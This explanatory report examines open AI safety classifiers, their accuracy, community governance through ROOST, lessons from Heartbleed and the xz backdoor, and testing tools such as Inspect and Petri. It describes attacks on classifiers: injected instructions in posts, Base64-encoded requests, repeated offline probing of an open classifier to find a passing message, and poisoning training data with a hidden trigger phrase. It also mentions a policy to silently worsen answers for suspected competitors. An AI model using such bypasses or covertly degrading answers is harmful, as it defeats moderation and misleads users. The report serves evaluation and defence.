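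Developers can also save time by having the classifier reason only about harder cases. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to do this. It reasoned about roughly a third of the policies and was as accurate as a version that always reasoned.

### Accuracy in benchmarks and on real posts

Most benchmarks report F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of violations that a classifier catches:

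F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The forum's fast classifier has an F1 of about 31%. On a benchmark in which half the messages are harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 94%. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how many false flags a forum will get.

Calvi and colleagues report that Shieldstral and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard both average an F1 of 84.9% on existing text benchmarks. They also built a test with categories that differed from Shieldstral's training categories, on which gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. Reasoning may have helped gpt-oss-safeguard apply unfamiliar rules, but it is also nearly seven times larger than Shieldstral.

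OpenAI's own, stricter test gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. The general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI has not released, scored 52.2%. Scores on this test can be low even when a model is usually right about each policy. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with unrelated errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

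*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 classifiers on a fixed set of harms. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 87.0% on users' prompts, 81.4% on final answers and 79.6% on the reasoning that models write before answering. It missed harmful content more often than it flagged harmless content. Some even smaller open classifiers did better, with PolyGuard-8B reaching 91.2% on prompts and YuFeng-XGuard-8B leading on answers and reasoning with 86.1% and 84.3%. Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5% on prompts. Even the leading classifiers did badly when attackers encoded their requests, for example in Base64, a standard way of turning data into plain characters. PolyGuard's score on reasoning fell to 15%.

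Majumdar and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using 4,000 Bluesky posts that they collected and labelled by hand. In a random sample of 1,000, 2.7% of posts broke the rules. Shieldstral caught 96% of these but flagged 34% of the whole sample, so its precision was 7%. Its F1 was 13% on the random sample, compared with 91% on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which did break the rules.

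The recall figures are rough because the random sample contained fewer than 30 violations. The number of false flags is more reliable, since the sample included over 900 harmless posts. Shieldstral also flagged 7% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, although none of those posts broke the rules.

General-purpose models did better with the same policy. The open-weight Gemma 4 had a precision of 42% and caught 67% of the violations, while Bluesky's own moderation had no false positives but caught only 12%. A community choosing an open classifier should also test a general-purpose open-weight model, since a model marketed as a safety classifier may not be the best for its forum.

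OpenAI acknowledges two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, so training one may be worth the effort for complex risks. Second, the model's reasoning takes enough time and computing power that it is hard to check everything on a large platform. Both limits favour companies, which have more labelled data and computing power than most communities.

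### When the classifier does not follow the policy

Letting users edit a policy is useful only if the classifier's verdicts change with it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking messages that broke a policy and deleting only the rule they broke from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier designed for custom policies, did so in only 36%.

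Image classifiers can also fail when the policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested models under five different policies, and Llama Guard scored 100 under one and zero under three others. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses pairs of test cases that have the same image but different policies and different correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both cases correctly, so it can't do well by, for instance, always flagging blood.

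Rules with exceptions are especially difficult to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. With about 16 separate rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got the full list right 38.6% of the time. That fell to 2.0% when the researchers added exceptions and conditions, and to 0.2% when they rewrote the policies with invented concepts. GPT-5.5, a much stronger closed model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% on the same three tests.

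The open model did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context. On the policies with exceptions, its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Communities that can split up their rules could benefit from this approach, but a policy in this group had 29 rules on average, so each conversation needed about 29 checks instead of one. Language models wrote these conversations and policies, and a real forum's rules may be simpler, though a forum might well write a rule with nested exceptions, such as "no medical advice, except from verified doctors, unless the user is a child".

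Two classifiers can also apply the same policy differently. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave the Bluesky posts the same labels, but Gemma labelled some posts rude that Qwen labelled safe. Gemma classified a crude insult to Christ as intolerance, while Qwen classified it as rudeness. Two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and often could not agree on which model was right. A community that lets its technical staff choose the classifier therefore gives them part of the rule-making.

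A message may also contain instructions meant for the classifier, such as "the moderators have already approved this post". OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models print a phrase that the system prompt had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the ordinary models they came from. These tests used a chat setting, but the classifier also receives its policy in the system prompt and the post as a user message, so forum users could try the same trick.

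The written reasoning should help moderators spot such failures, but it is not always reliable. OpenAI warns that it can include invented content, even rules that are not in the policy. Wu and colleagues compared the explanations of four classifiers with the passages that justified each verdict, and all four scored below 15% for overlap. Their measure counts shared words, so it also penalises an explanation that correctly describes a threat without quoting it. Moderators should check the reasoning against the message before relying on it in an appeal.

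### Languages other than English

Stepanov and Smechov describe two ways classifiers built around English fail elsewhere. The classifiers can miss translated versions of harmful content, and they can miss harms that are specific to a culture and have no English equivalent. Stepanov and Smechov trained their multilingual classifiers on machine translations in 23 languages. This helps with the first problem but not the second, because translated English examples would not include, for instance, an insult that exists only in Yoruba.

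In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, 17 of the 18 classifiers scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. But Chinese is one of the best-represented languages in AI training data, so this result is weak evidence of how classifiers perform in languages with less training data.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard's general knowledge in 14 languages by having it answer questions as a chatbot, but did not test how well it classifies content in languages other than English. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger version scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba on the knowledge test. A model that is weaker in a language will probably also make more mistakes when it applies a policy in that language.

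Mistral lists 12 languages for Shieldstral, none of them from India or sub-Saharan Africa, and says it is still working on language coverage. On a test of toxic prompts in 28 languages, Shieldstral scored an F1 of 70.3%, compared with 83.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 86.1% for a small classifier from the chip company Nvidia. The woman who writes to a chatbot in a mixture of Hindi and English might therefore get little benefit from a carefully written Indian policy. Her community would need to test the classifier on messages like hers, and perhaps train it further.

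### Agents that use tools

An AI agent can cause harm without writing anything offensive, for example by emailing a customer database to the wrong address. To catch this, a classifier has to read the record of the agent's actions. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that classifiers trained on one kind of input often fail on another, even when the harm is the same. A classifier designed for agents' records did well on them but worse on custom policies, while one designed for policy violations had the opposite problem.

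Researchers presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a user's request, a conversation and an agent's record of its actions, and trained a small classifier to give the same verdict on every form. Its F1 on three tests with unfamiliar formats or policies rose by an average of 45 points. This suggests that much of the classifier's earlier failure came from the format and that developers can fix it fairly easily.

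Confidence scores were unreliable too. When a classifier reports 90% confidence, it should be right about 90% of the time. Every public classifier that Pham and colleagues tested missed this standard by more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. Services often block high-confidence cases automatically and send the rest to a person, so these errors lead them to block harmless actions or let harmful ones through without review.

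False flags also do more damage to agents, because a single one can stop a whole task. If a classifier wrongly stops 2% of harmless steps, an agent that needs 20 steps has about a one-in-three chance of being interrupted. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured this effect on agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. Without a safeguard, one agent completed 62% of its safe tasks. When a classifier called EMBGuard checked its plans, it completed 45%. When Llama Guard checked what the agent perceived instead of what it planned, the agent completed 59%.

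### The argument from iteration

Advocates of open safeguards argue that communities can improve them through use. Members notice a mistake, change the policy and see whether the new version works better. Over time the safeguard should fit the community more closely and keep up with new kinds of harm.

When Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models detailed rules for applying each Bluesky label, instead of just the labels and their descriptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 scores rose by up to 25%. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers used rules from Hive, which supplies Bluesky's automated moderation. For the best models, examples of past decisions worked about as well as written rules, but the examples made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower.

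There is also good evidence that editable policies let safeguards change quickly, though it comes mainly from a company that controls the whole system. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the product. It says that changing a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all the computing power, more than most communities could supply.

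*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a similar practice in a safeguard for AI agents. Staff change the policy by editing a configuration file that colleagues review, without releasing new software. The system wrongly blocks less than 1% of harmless traffic and lets through less than 2% of harmful traffic. Those are good results, although a 1% error rate on harmless traffic would still mean up to 9,950 false flags in the forum example.

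These cases show that a company can revise its policies without releasing its classifier. OpenAI was already editing Safety Reasoner's policies before it released gpt-oss-safeguard. An open classifier lets other people do the same with their own rules, and OpenAI wrote its teen policies as prompts so that developers could adapt them. The chat service Discord helped to test gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, and ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, praised its ability to interpret different policies. But praise from testers is much weaker evidence than a measured fall in harm on a community's own service. Majumdar and colleagues say that the effect of changing policies on a live platform is still an open question.

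Moderators also need to see the classifier's mistakes to improve the policy. Users complain when a forum removes a harmless post, but they may never report a harmful one that it missed. If moderators respond only to complaints about removals, they will keep loosening the policy. To find missed violations, they have to read messages that the classifier did not flag. In the example with the fast classifier alone, they would need to read about 2,000 of these to find one violation.

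## Whether public inspection makes safeguards stronger

A forum's moderators can read only a small sample of the messages their classifier lets through, and advocates of open safeguards expect outsiders to find many of the mistakes the moderators miss. In *Preserving Agency*, Pistilli argues that security researchers, other developers and many kinds of users can try to break a public safeguard, while only the small team that built a hidden one can test it. Pistilli also thinks secrecy achieves little, because people who intend serious harm already have capable AI systems and can build their own tools.

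Public inspection protects people only if the safeguard is visible and someone with the right skills examines it, finds a flaw and reports it instead of exploiting it. A maintainer, the person responsible for a project's upkeep, then has to fix the flaw, and users have to install the fix.

Suppose a safeguard is public and outsiders find 50% of its flaws. They report 80% of the flaws they find, maintainers fix 70% of those, and 40% of users install each fix:

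0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11

The average user is then protected from about 11% of the flaws, even though most of the steps work at least half the time. If nobody installs the fixes, users are protected from none of the flaws, no matter how many experts look for them.

Suppose a company with a closed safeguard has staff and testers who find only 20% of the flaws but report 90% of those, and the company fixes 90% of the reported ones. The company runs the safeguard on its own servers, so every user gets each fix at once. Users are then protected from 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1, or about 16%, of the flaws. In this invented comparison, people find two and a half times as many flaws in the open safeguard, but its users are less protected. Other figures would favour the open one, so whether public inspection makes a safeguard stronger depends on how well each step works in practice.

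### Kerckhoffs's principle

Pistilli's argument comes from cybersecurity, where designers distrust systems that depend on secrecy. The idea goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. Petitcolas explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023) that, under the second and third rules, an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble, and the key should be easy to change. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

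A modern cipher can meet this standard because its method and its key are separate. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who knows how the cipher works still has far too many keys to try. If a key leaks, its owners can replace it and keep the same method. Petitcolas concludes that any security system should have as few secrets as possible and make them easy to replace.

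Kerckhoffs did not require designers to publish their methods. Petitcolas points out that designers only need to treat a method as public while they are creating it. An AI company could follow the principle by keeping its filter private and having staff with full access try to defeat it. The case for publishing also depends on outsiders inspecting the filter and finding flaws the staff missed.

### A classifier has no key

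The comparison with ciphers does not hold for safety classifiers, because neither a classifier's weights nor its policy can be replaced quickly, as a key can, while everything else stays public. Anyone who downloads the classifier can try different messages on it until one gets through, then send only that message to a service that uses the same classifier, so the service never receives the failed attempts.

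Suppose each reworded message has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others. If a service suspends accounts after ten attempts, an attacker with one account succeeds about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). An attacker with a private copy of the classifier who makes 500 attempts succeeds over 99% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Attackers can narrow the gap by opening more accounts, but this takes effort and creates a pattern the company could detect.

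Researchers call an attack "black-box" if the attacker can only send inputs and observe the results, and "white-box" if the attacker also has the model's weights. White-box attacks are generally more effective, because the weights let an attacker calculate which changes to an input would affect the model's output instead of guessing. But black-box attacks often work too, and an attack developed on one model sometimes succeeds against another. Attackers can therefore use an open classifier to develop attacks that may also work against closed ones.

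Secrecy alone is not enough, since skilled attackers still get past the private safeguards of leading companies. It probably delays attacks and makes them take more effort, which helps against casual misuse but much less against a patient attacker.

A service that uses open tools can still keep some things secret. In *Open by Design*, Bertucio argues that ROOST's public code does not give attackers what they need, because it contains no platform's own signals or decision rules. A forum could run a public classifier, for example, without revealing the score at which it blocks a message or how it weighs an account's history. Keeping the threshold secret fits Petitcolas's advice, since the forum can change it in minutes if someone leaks it. But the threshold is a weak secret, because an attacker can learn a lot about it by posting messages and seeing which ones disappear.

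The forum could gain more protection by hiding its whole policy, but then its members could not examine or contest the rules. Pistilli and Kaffee make this complaint about OpenAI. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and keep only the thresholds and account signals private.

Hidden rules also get less correction from outside. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a product's answers if a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers criticised the policy and Anthropic reversed it. Konwinski concludes that "safety is error correction" and that more people should be able to take part. But the critics needed only to know that the rule existed, not to download a classifier or Anthropic's model, so a company could allow much of this kind of correction just by publishing its rules.

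### Many eyes and Heartbleed

Open-source developers often say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, put the claim this way in 1999 and named it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. It means that if enough people examine and use a program, someone will quickly understand almost any problem and see how to fix it.

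Robert Glass, who wrote about software engineering, called Eric Raymond's claim that bugs are easy to find when enough people look at the code a fallacy. Research on code reviews suggested that the benefit of adding reviewers drops sharply after two to four. Google's popular open-source projects had a 27% higher rate of bug fixes than its less popular ones, which is some evidence for Raymond's claim. But popular projects may also get more paid staff time, so the extra fixes may not come from having more reviewers.

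In *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*, Newton (2025) argues that public inspection makes safety tools stronger. Newton says open security software has mostly made people safer because many people examine it, and gives OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors, as a popular example. OpenSSL also contained Heartbleed, one of the most serious flaws in the history of the internet.

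The flaw was in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short text and states its length, and the second sends the same text back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send the word "bird", claim that it had 500 letters, and receive "bird" followed by 496 characters from the server's memory, which might include passwords or the private key that protected the whole site. Li, Weaver and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were exposed.

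One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the code and missed the mistake. The code was then public for over two years while much of the internet relied on it, but too few skilled people inspected it. The project received only about $2,000 a year in donations, so it could hardly pay anyone to look for flaws.

In spring 2014, Google's security team and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL at about the same time. Google reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April, and the project released a fix on 7 April. The Linux Foundation soon set up a fund for neglected open-source projects and promised to use it to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

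Installing the fix took far longer. The 500 most visited websites were safe within 48 hours, but smaller operators were slow. ITPro's *Heartbleed bug still a risk for 300,000 unpatched servers* reported that around 600,000 servers were vulnerable at first and 318,239 a month later. The number then fell by only 9,000 more, leaving over half of the original servers exposed. Li and colleagues found that contacting operators directly raised the rate of patching by nearly half, so the public announcement had evidently not reached or persuaded many of them.

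Small forums that run their own safeguards are more like the smaller server operators than the top 500 websites, and they may have no one whose job is to watch for updates. Fixes to open models may also go unused, because nobody can force people to update copies they have already downloaded.

### The xz backdoor

The Heartbleed flaw was accidental, but an attacker deliberately added a flaw to xz, a file-compression tool found in most versions of Linux, after becoming one of its maintainers.

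LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* explains that Lasse Collin had maintained xz alone for years in his own time. Around late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful code. According to Securelist, Tan and two other identities pressed Collin in the summer of 2022 to hand over the project. Techdirt's *The Story Behind The XZ Backdoor Is Way More Fascinating* (2024) says users complained that Collin was too slow to fix things. Tan eventually became co-maintainer and, according to The Intercept (2024), could then add code without anyone else's approval.

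According to a University of Calgary course blog, Tan added 48,000 lines of code between becoming co-maintainer in 2023 and the discovery of the backdoor, while Collin added 10,000. The two accounted for 96% of all contributions the project had ever received. Almost any programmer could have inspected xz, but in practice its upkeep depended on Collin and the attacker, Tan.

The backdoor affected the software that administrators use to log in to computers remotely. Cox explains in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that it checked for hidden commands at the start of a connection and let the attacker run any command without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered it while investigating why a program was using more processing power than expected, and his discovery became public on 29 March 2024. By then the code was in some test versions of Linux and in openSUSE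 Tumbleweed, which is updated continuously, but LWN thought it unlikely that anyone had used the backdoor yet.

Techdirt argues that people found the backdoor, and found it fairly quickly, because the software was open. This is partly right. Freund first noticed a symptom that might also have appeared in a closed product, but public code made it easier for him to trace the cause and for others to confirm it. However, Tan could take over part of the project without an employer, an interview or a confirmed identity. A company can hire a malicious employee too, but an outsider would find it harder to gain control there by wearing down one tired person, as can happen in a volunteer project.

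The case also shows that the 70% repair figure in the invented calculation depends on maintainers wanting to fix flaws. If an attacker becomes a maintainer, more reports may only help the attacker learn which weaknesses other people have noticed.

### Inspecting weights instead of code

Inspecting a classifier mostly means testing it, because nobody can read its billions of weights the way a skilled programmer can read OpenSSL's code line by line. A malicious contributor could add training examples that teach a classifier to ignore any message containing a rare phrase, and testers who did not know the phrase would probably never try it. Publishing the training data would make such tampering easier to detect, but open-weight releases usually omit it.

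AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. ROOST, whose Model Community brings together developers and users of open safety models, acknowledges that ordinary open-source development does not transfer neatly to AI models, which need sensitive training data and a great deal of computing power. Programmers can submit corrected code for Osprey, ROOST's software for applying rules, but users who report a mistake in gpt-oss-safeguard usually have to wait for OpenAI to train a better version.

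Public inspection should therefore work best on written policies and the ordinary software around a classifier. A parent or a counsellor can read a policy, find a bad rule and suggest a better one.

The ROOST Model Community has done some useful inspection. Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that 75 people attended its first hackathon in December 2025. One team tested what gpt-oss-safeguard approved when it had no policy, to find out whether it had built-in preferences. Another tested policies in other languages for humanitarian work. Ponak reports in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that ROOST's tests found Shieldstral works better with detailed policies than with short ones. A forum can write more detailed policies without waiting for Mistral to change the weights.

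Download figures are a poor measure of how many people inspect a safeguard. Chang and colleagues report over 40,000 monthly downloads of gpt-oss-safeguard within weeks of its release, and 90.5 million for an older classifier that detects sexual images. Most people who ran websites using OpenSSL never examined its code, and most people who download a classifier probably just want it to work. A better measure would be how many outsiders reported flaws and how many of those flaws were fixed.

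### What AI flaw-finding tools changed

By 2026, AI models could find previously unknown flaws in software with little human help. This weakens one of the main objections to the "many eyes" claim, because a model can review a neglected project even if no expert has taken an interest in it. Heartbleed, for example, came from a missing length check, a familiar kind of mistake that a current model would have a good chance of finding if asked to review the code.

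Attackers can use the same models on the same public code. They can also compare a new version with the old one to find the flaw the maintainers fixed, then attack anyone who has not updated. The 300,000 servers still vulnerable months after Heartbleed would be in more danger today.

If AI tools in the invented example raise the share of flaws that people find from 50% to 95%, and nothing else changes, the average user's protection rises from 11% to 21%. But maintainers now have nearly twice as many reports to read, including false alarms. If they fix only 35% of the reported flaws instead of 70%, protection falls back to 11%. Projects can use AI to write repairs too, but after the xz backdoor, maintainers have good reason to check code from strangers carefully, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

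AI models can also write thousands of test messages for a classifier. This should uncover many more mistakes, but someone still has to fix them by revising the policy or retraining the model, then check that the change has not caused new mistakes elsewhere. Because AI has made flaws easier to find, having enough people to maintain safeguards is more important.

### ROOST and the cost of upkeep

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, is the most ambitious attempt so far to provide that upkeep. Its president, Camille François, drafted the 2023 open letter on openness and safety. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) put its initial funding at more than $27 million, from Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. François puts it at $28 million in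 *Launching ROOST*. Philanthropic groups such as the Knight Foundation also contributed. According to Particle.news' *Tech Leaders Launch ROOST to Revolutionize Online Safety with Open-Source Tools*, the money was for the first four years, or about $7 million a year.

Newton explains why companies wanted shared tools. Smyte, a start-up, scanned content for abuse and spam on behalf of other companies. Twitter bought it in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord, one of those customers, had to build its own system from scratch. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, said that companies such as Snap and Reddit had already built what Discord needed but had kept it to themselves.

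ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Users can keep their copies even if OpenAI loses interest, but a copy that nobody updates will become less useful as people find new ways around it.

By November 2026, ROOST had three main projects:

| Project | What it does | Where it came from | Progress |
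|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens and helps staff investigate abuse | Discord built and donated it | Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it |
| Coop | Sends flagged material to human reviewers, records their decisions and reports child sexual abuse material | ROOST bought the technology behind Cove, a commercial product | Version 1.0 came out in June 2026 |
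| Model Community | Shares safety models, sample policies and advice | OpenAI, Mistral, Roblox and others supply the models | Includes gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and a suicide-prevention classifier from the research institute Mila |

Organisations are using these tools. ROOST says Osprey processes over 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that one company with tens of millions of users estimates it has cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. The messaging platform Kyodo says Coop caught threats it had previously missed. The claims about Coop are customers' accounts in a launch announcement, and they are better evidence that the tools are affordable and usable than that they reduce harm.

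ROOST does less of the upkeep itself than its budget might suggest. In May 2026, 15 months after the launch, it said it had received many contributions from the community but had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team. It did have other staff, and its hosting arrangements allow for contracted engineers. But Coop was about to become "production-ready" software for reporting child abuse, and such a project needs people available to fix failures at any time.

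Bertucio de Hollembeak says in *Releasing and consuming open source* that tools released only for transparency need no maintenance, while tools that many organisations rely on need regular repairs and attention to users' feedback. The claim about transparency releases makes sense for a document that explains how a platform counts violations. It is less convincing for a working classifier, because publishing it lets attackers find flaws that nobody has promised to fix.

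### How independent ROOST is

ROOST's board extends beyond its funders. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* listed ten members in June 2026, including two from the founding companies: Smith of Discord, who co-chairs the board, and Vincent Courson of Google. Among the others were Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang. Maria Ressa and two others joined later in the year. François said in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* that the first board would anchor ROOST's independence.

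The companies have a stronger presence on the technical committee, which guides what ROOST builds. Three of its eight members worked for Roblox, Discord and OpenAI, and two more worked for GitHub and the payment services Cash App and Afterpay. Their knowledge of how safety teams work is a good reason to include them, but they may be slower to notice what a volunteer moderator or a women's helpline needs.

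Users have little formal power. According to ROOST's *Project Roles*, the board appoints the technical committee, and ROOST appoints each project's first maintainers and can replace them. Community members "do not have any explicit permissions", though ROOST consults them and holds open meetings. This is closer to consultation than to control on the ladder of participation. ROOST calls its approach "minimum viable governance", meaning it adds formal rules only when a project needs them. This suits a young organisation but leaves the founders in charge until they decide otherwise.

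ROOST argues that open licences limit its power, because anyone who dislikes its decisions can "fork" a project, which means copying the code and developing it separately. Bluesky has engineers and could probably do this with Osprey. A small forum could copy the code just as easily, but it would have to maintain the software alone, which is the problem ROOST exists to solve. Forking a classifier is harder still for anyone without the data and computing power to retrain it.

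The funders probably have the most influence over what never gets built or released. ROOST does not develop new detection models, so its Model Community depends on what companies choose to share. In its first-year review, ROOST (2025) said some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. ROOST also leaves each platform to write its own rules, so a company can support ROOST generously and keep its own filter policies private.

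In November 2026, ROOST announced a study of how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. ROOST describes the research as independent, although its leader, Rebecca Portnoff, also sits on the technical committee. If the study includes tools from ROOST's backers and reports unflattering results, that would be good evidence of independence. Getting funding from more sources and letting users elect some seats would also make ROOST more independent. For now, its backers can't take back what ROOST has released, but they have considerable influence over what it does next.

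### Who answers when a shared safeguard fails

Suppose a volunteer-run forum uses an open classifier to find messages from adults grooming children. A flaw makes it miss an obvious threat, and a child is harmed. The volunteer who maintains the classifier may never have heard of the forum. The company that trained it may have released a fix months ago, and the forum's only technical moderator may have been on holiday.

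Open-source licences usually put most of the risk on whoever uses the software. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, provides the work without a warranty and limits the contributors' liability as far as the law allows. OpenAI says it gives no hands-on help or debugging support to people who run its open-weight models themselves. It accepts bug reports for its own sample code, but refers people with problems in other software to its developers.

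This is understandable, because volunteers would be foolish to contribute if they could lose their homes over unpaid work, and a company might release nothing if it were responsible for every modified copy. But the arrangement leaves responsibility with the forum, which may be the party least able to find or repair the flaw.

The forum also keeps its legal duties when it adopts someone else's tool. In the United States, online services must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. ROOST says that over 8% of the technology industry's reports in 2024 had too little information for the centre to work out where the offence happened or which police force should investigate. Coop has better default forms to reduce this problem, but the service using Coop must still file the report.

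One solution is to pay a vendor to take on more of the responsibility, though this brings back a cost that free tools were supposed to remove. Bertucio de Hollembeak explains that an organisation that runs ROOST's tools itself has the most control but must install updates and keep everything working. It can instead hire a vendor such as Musubi, which runs a version of Coop for its customers. The vendor normally handles updates, and a contract can state what happens if it fails to. Customers can move to another vendor or run the software themselves, so they are less likely to be stranded as Smyte's were.

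Pistilli favours a public role and points to Dual Governance, a proposal by Avijit Ghosh and colleagues in which regulators evaluate community-built safeguards, certify the good ones and list them in a public registry. A small forum could then choose a tool without testing it from scratch. But a certificate for a classifier would cover specific weights and policies. If the forum rewrote its policy, the regulators' tests might no longer apply, and regulators could not repeat them after every edit.

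A workable version could have the developer disclose known weaknesses and say how long it will provide fixes, a named maintainer handle reports, and the forum test its own policy and install updates. Volunteers could promise less than a company, as long as they said so clearly. A forum that protects children could then avoid tools that nobody has agreed to maintain, or pay someone to maintain them.

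## Shared tests, public red teaming and flaw reports

A forum that runs an open classifier can test it on its own computer as often as it likes. Someone testing ChatGPT or Claude has to go through the company that runs it, so how much they can learn depends on what the company lets them see.

Most outsiders can only send prompts and read the replies. This is enough to catch a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but not for some measurements. François and colleagues point out that interfaces such as Azure's and GPT-4's did not return probability scores, so developers could not calculate how well these systems separated harmful from harmless content at different thresholds.

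A few organisations get deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, test their internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR could also review evidence the companies had not published and read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and they can continue even if its maker dislikes the results. Government institutes have tested Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Publishing a test lets outsiders check how someone else reached a result, but it doesn't give them any more access to a closed model.

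### How a test runs in Inspect

*Inspect* is free software for testing both closed and open-weight language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

The tester first supplies a dataset, usually a table that pairs each prompt with a correct answer or grading guidance. One of Inspect's tutorials includes a prompt on how to store passwords securely for a login system. The target answer is to use a strong hashing algorithm with salt, which scrambles each password so that a thief cannot easily recover it.

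Next, a component called the solver gets an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the prompt once. To test an agent, the solver gives the model tools and lets it work over many turns in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the model's actions from affecting real systems.

A scorer then grades the answer. It can look for an exact match, but a correct answer about passwords could take many forms, so Inspect can have a language model compare the answer with the target. In the password test, the model being tested grades its own answer unless the tester specifies a different model. A safety tester should specify a different one, since a model that gives bad security advice may also fail to recognise it.

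Finally, Inspect saves a log of the run, which the tester can publish. Other people can read individual answers and see whether a poor score came from the model or from a mistake by the grader. They can also judge whether a difference between two models means anything. Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 questions safely. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary with a different set of questions, is:

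√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021

The model's true rate could easily be four percentage points higher or lower, so a score of 92% is not enough to show that a rival model is safer.

Many testers have adopted Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute uses it for many of its own tests of leading models, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had built its own software and run tens of thousands of samples on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* says that Apollo switched after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work.

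### Who keeps the tests working

Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made tests, many of them from a companion library called Inspect Evals. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who helped run the library, concluded after eight months that tests need more specialised infrastructure, statistics and coordination than ordinary software.

Like other shared safeguards, the library soon faced a shortage of maintenance time. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from September 2025, lists the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND among the users. Yet the maintainers expected to have only about two-thirds of the engineering time they needed to answer bug reports and proposed changes on schedule, so they asked for $50,000 to cover three months.

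Government staff told the maintainers that they did not fully trust the tests and had to recheck them. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for instance because of a badly configured tool. A silent failure is worse in a safety test, because a model that could not use its tools may look harmless when it is not.

Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the library. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026) explains that only approved contributors may submit code changes. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it, or list their own test in a public register. The project is less open than it was, but the maintainers have less unfamiliar code to check, and a report with logs is much easier to act on than a complaint that a score looks wrong.

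### Petri and AILuminate

Inspect mostly runs questions and tasks that people have already written. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has one AI model improvise a conversation with another. The tester briefly describes a scenario. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates any tools and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Finally, a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or helping with a harmful request.

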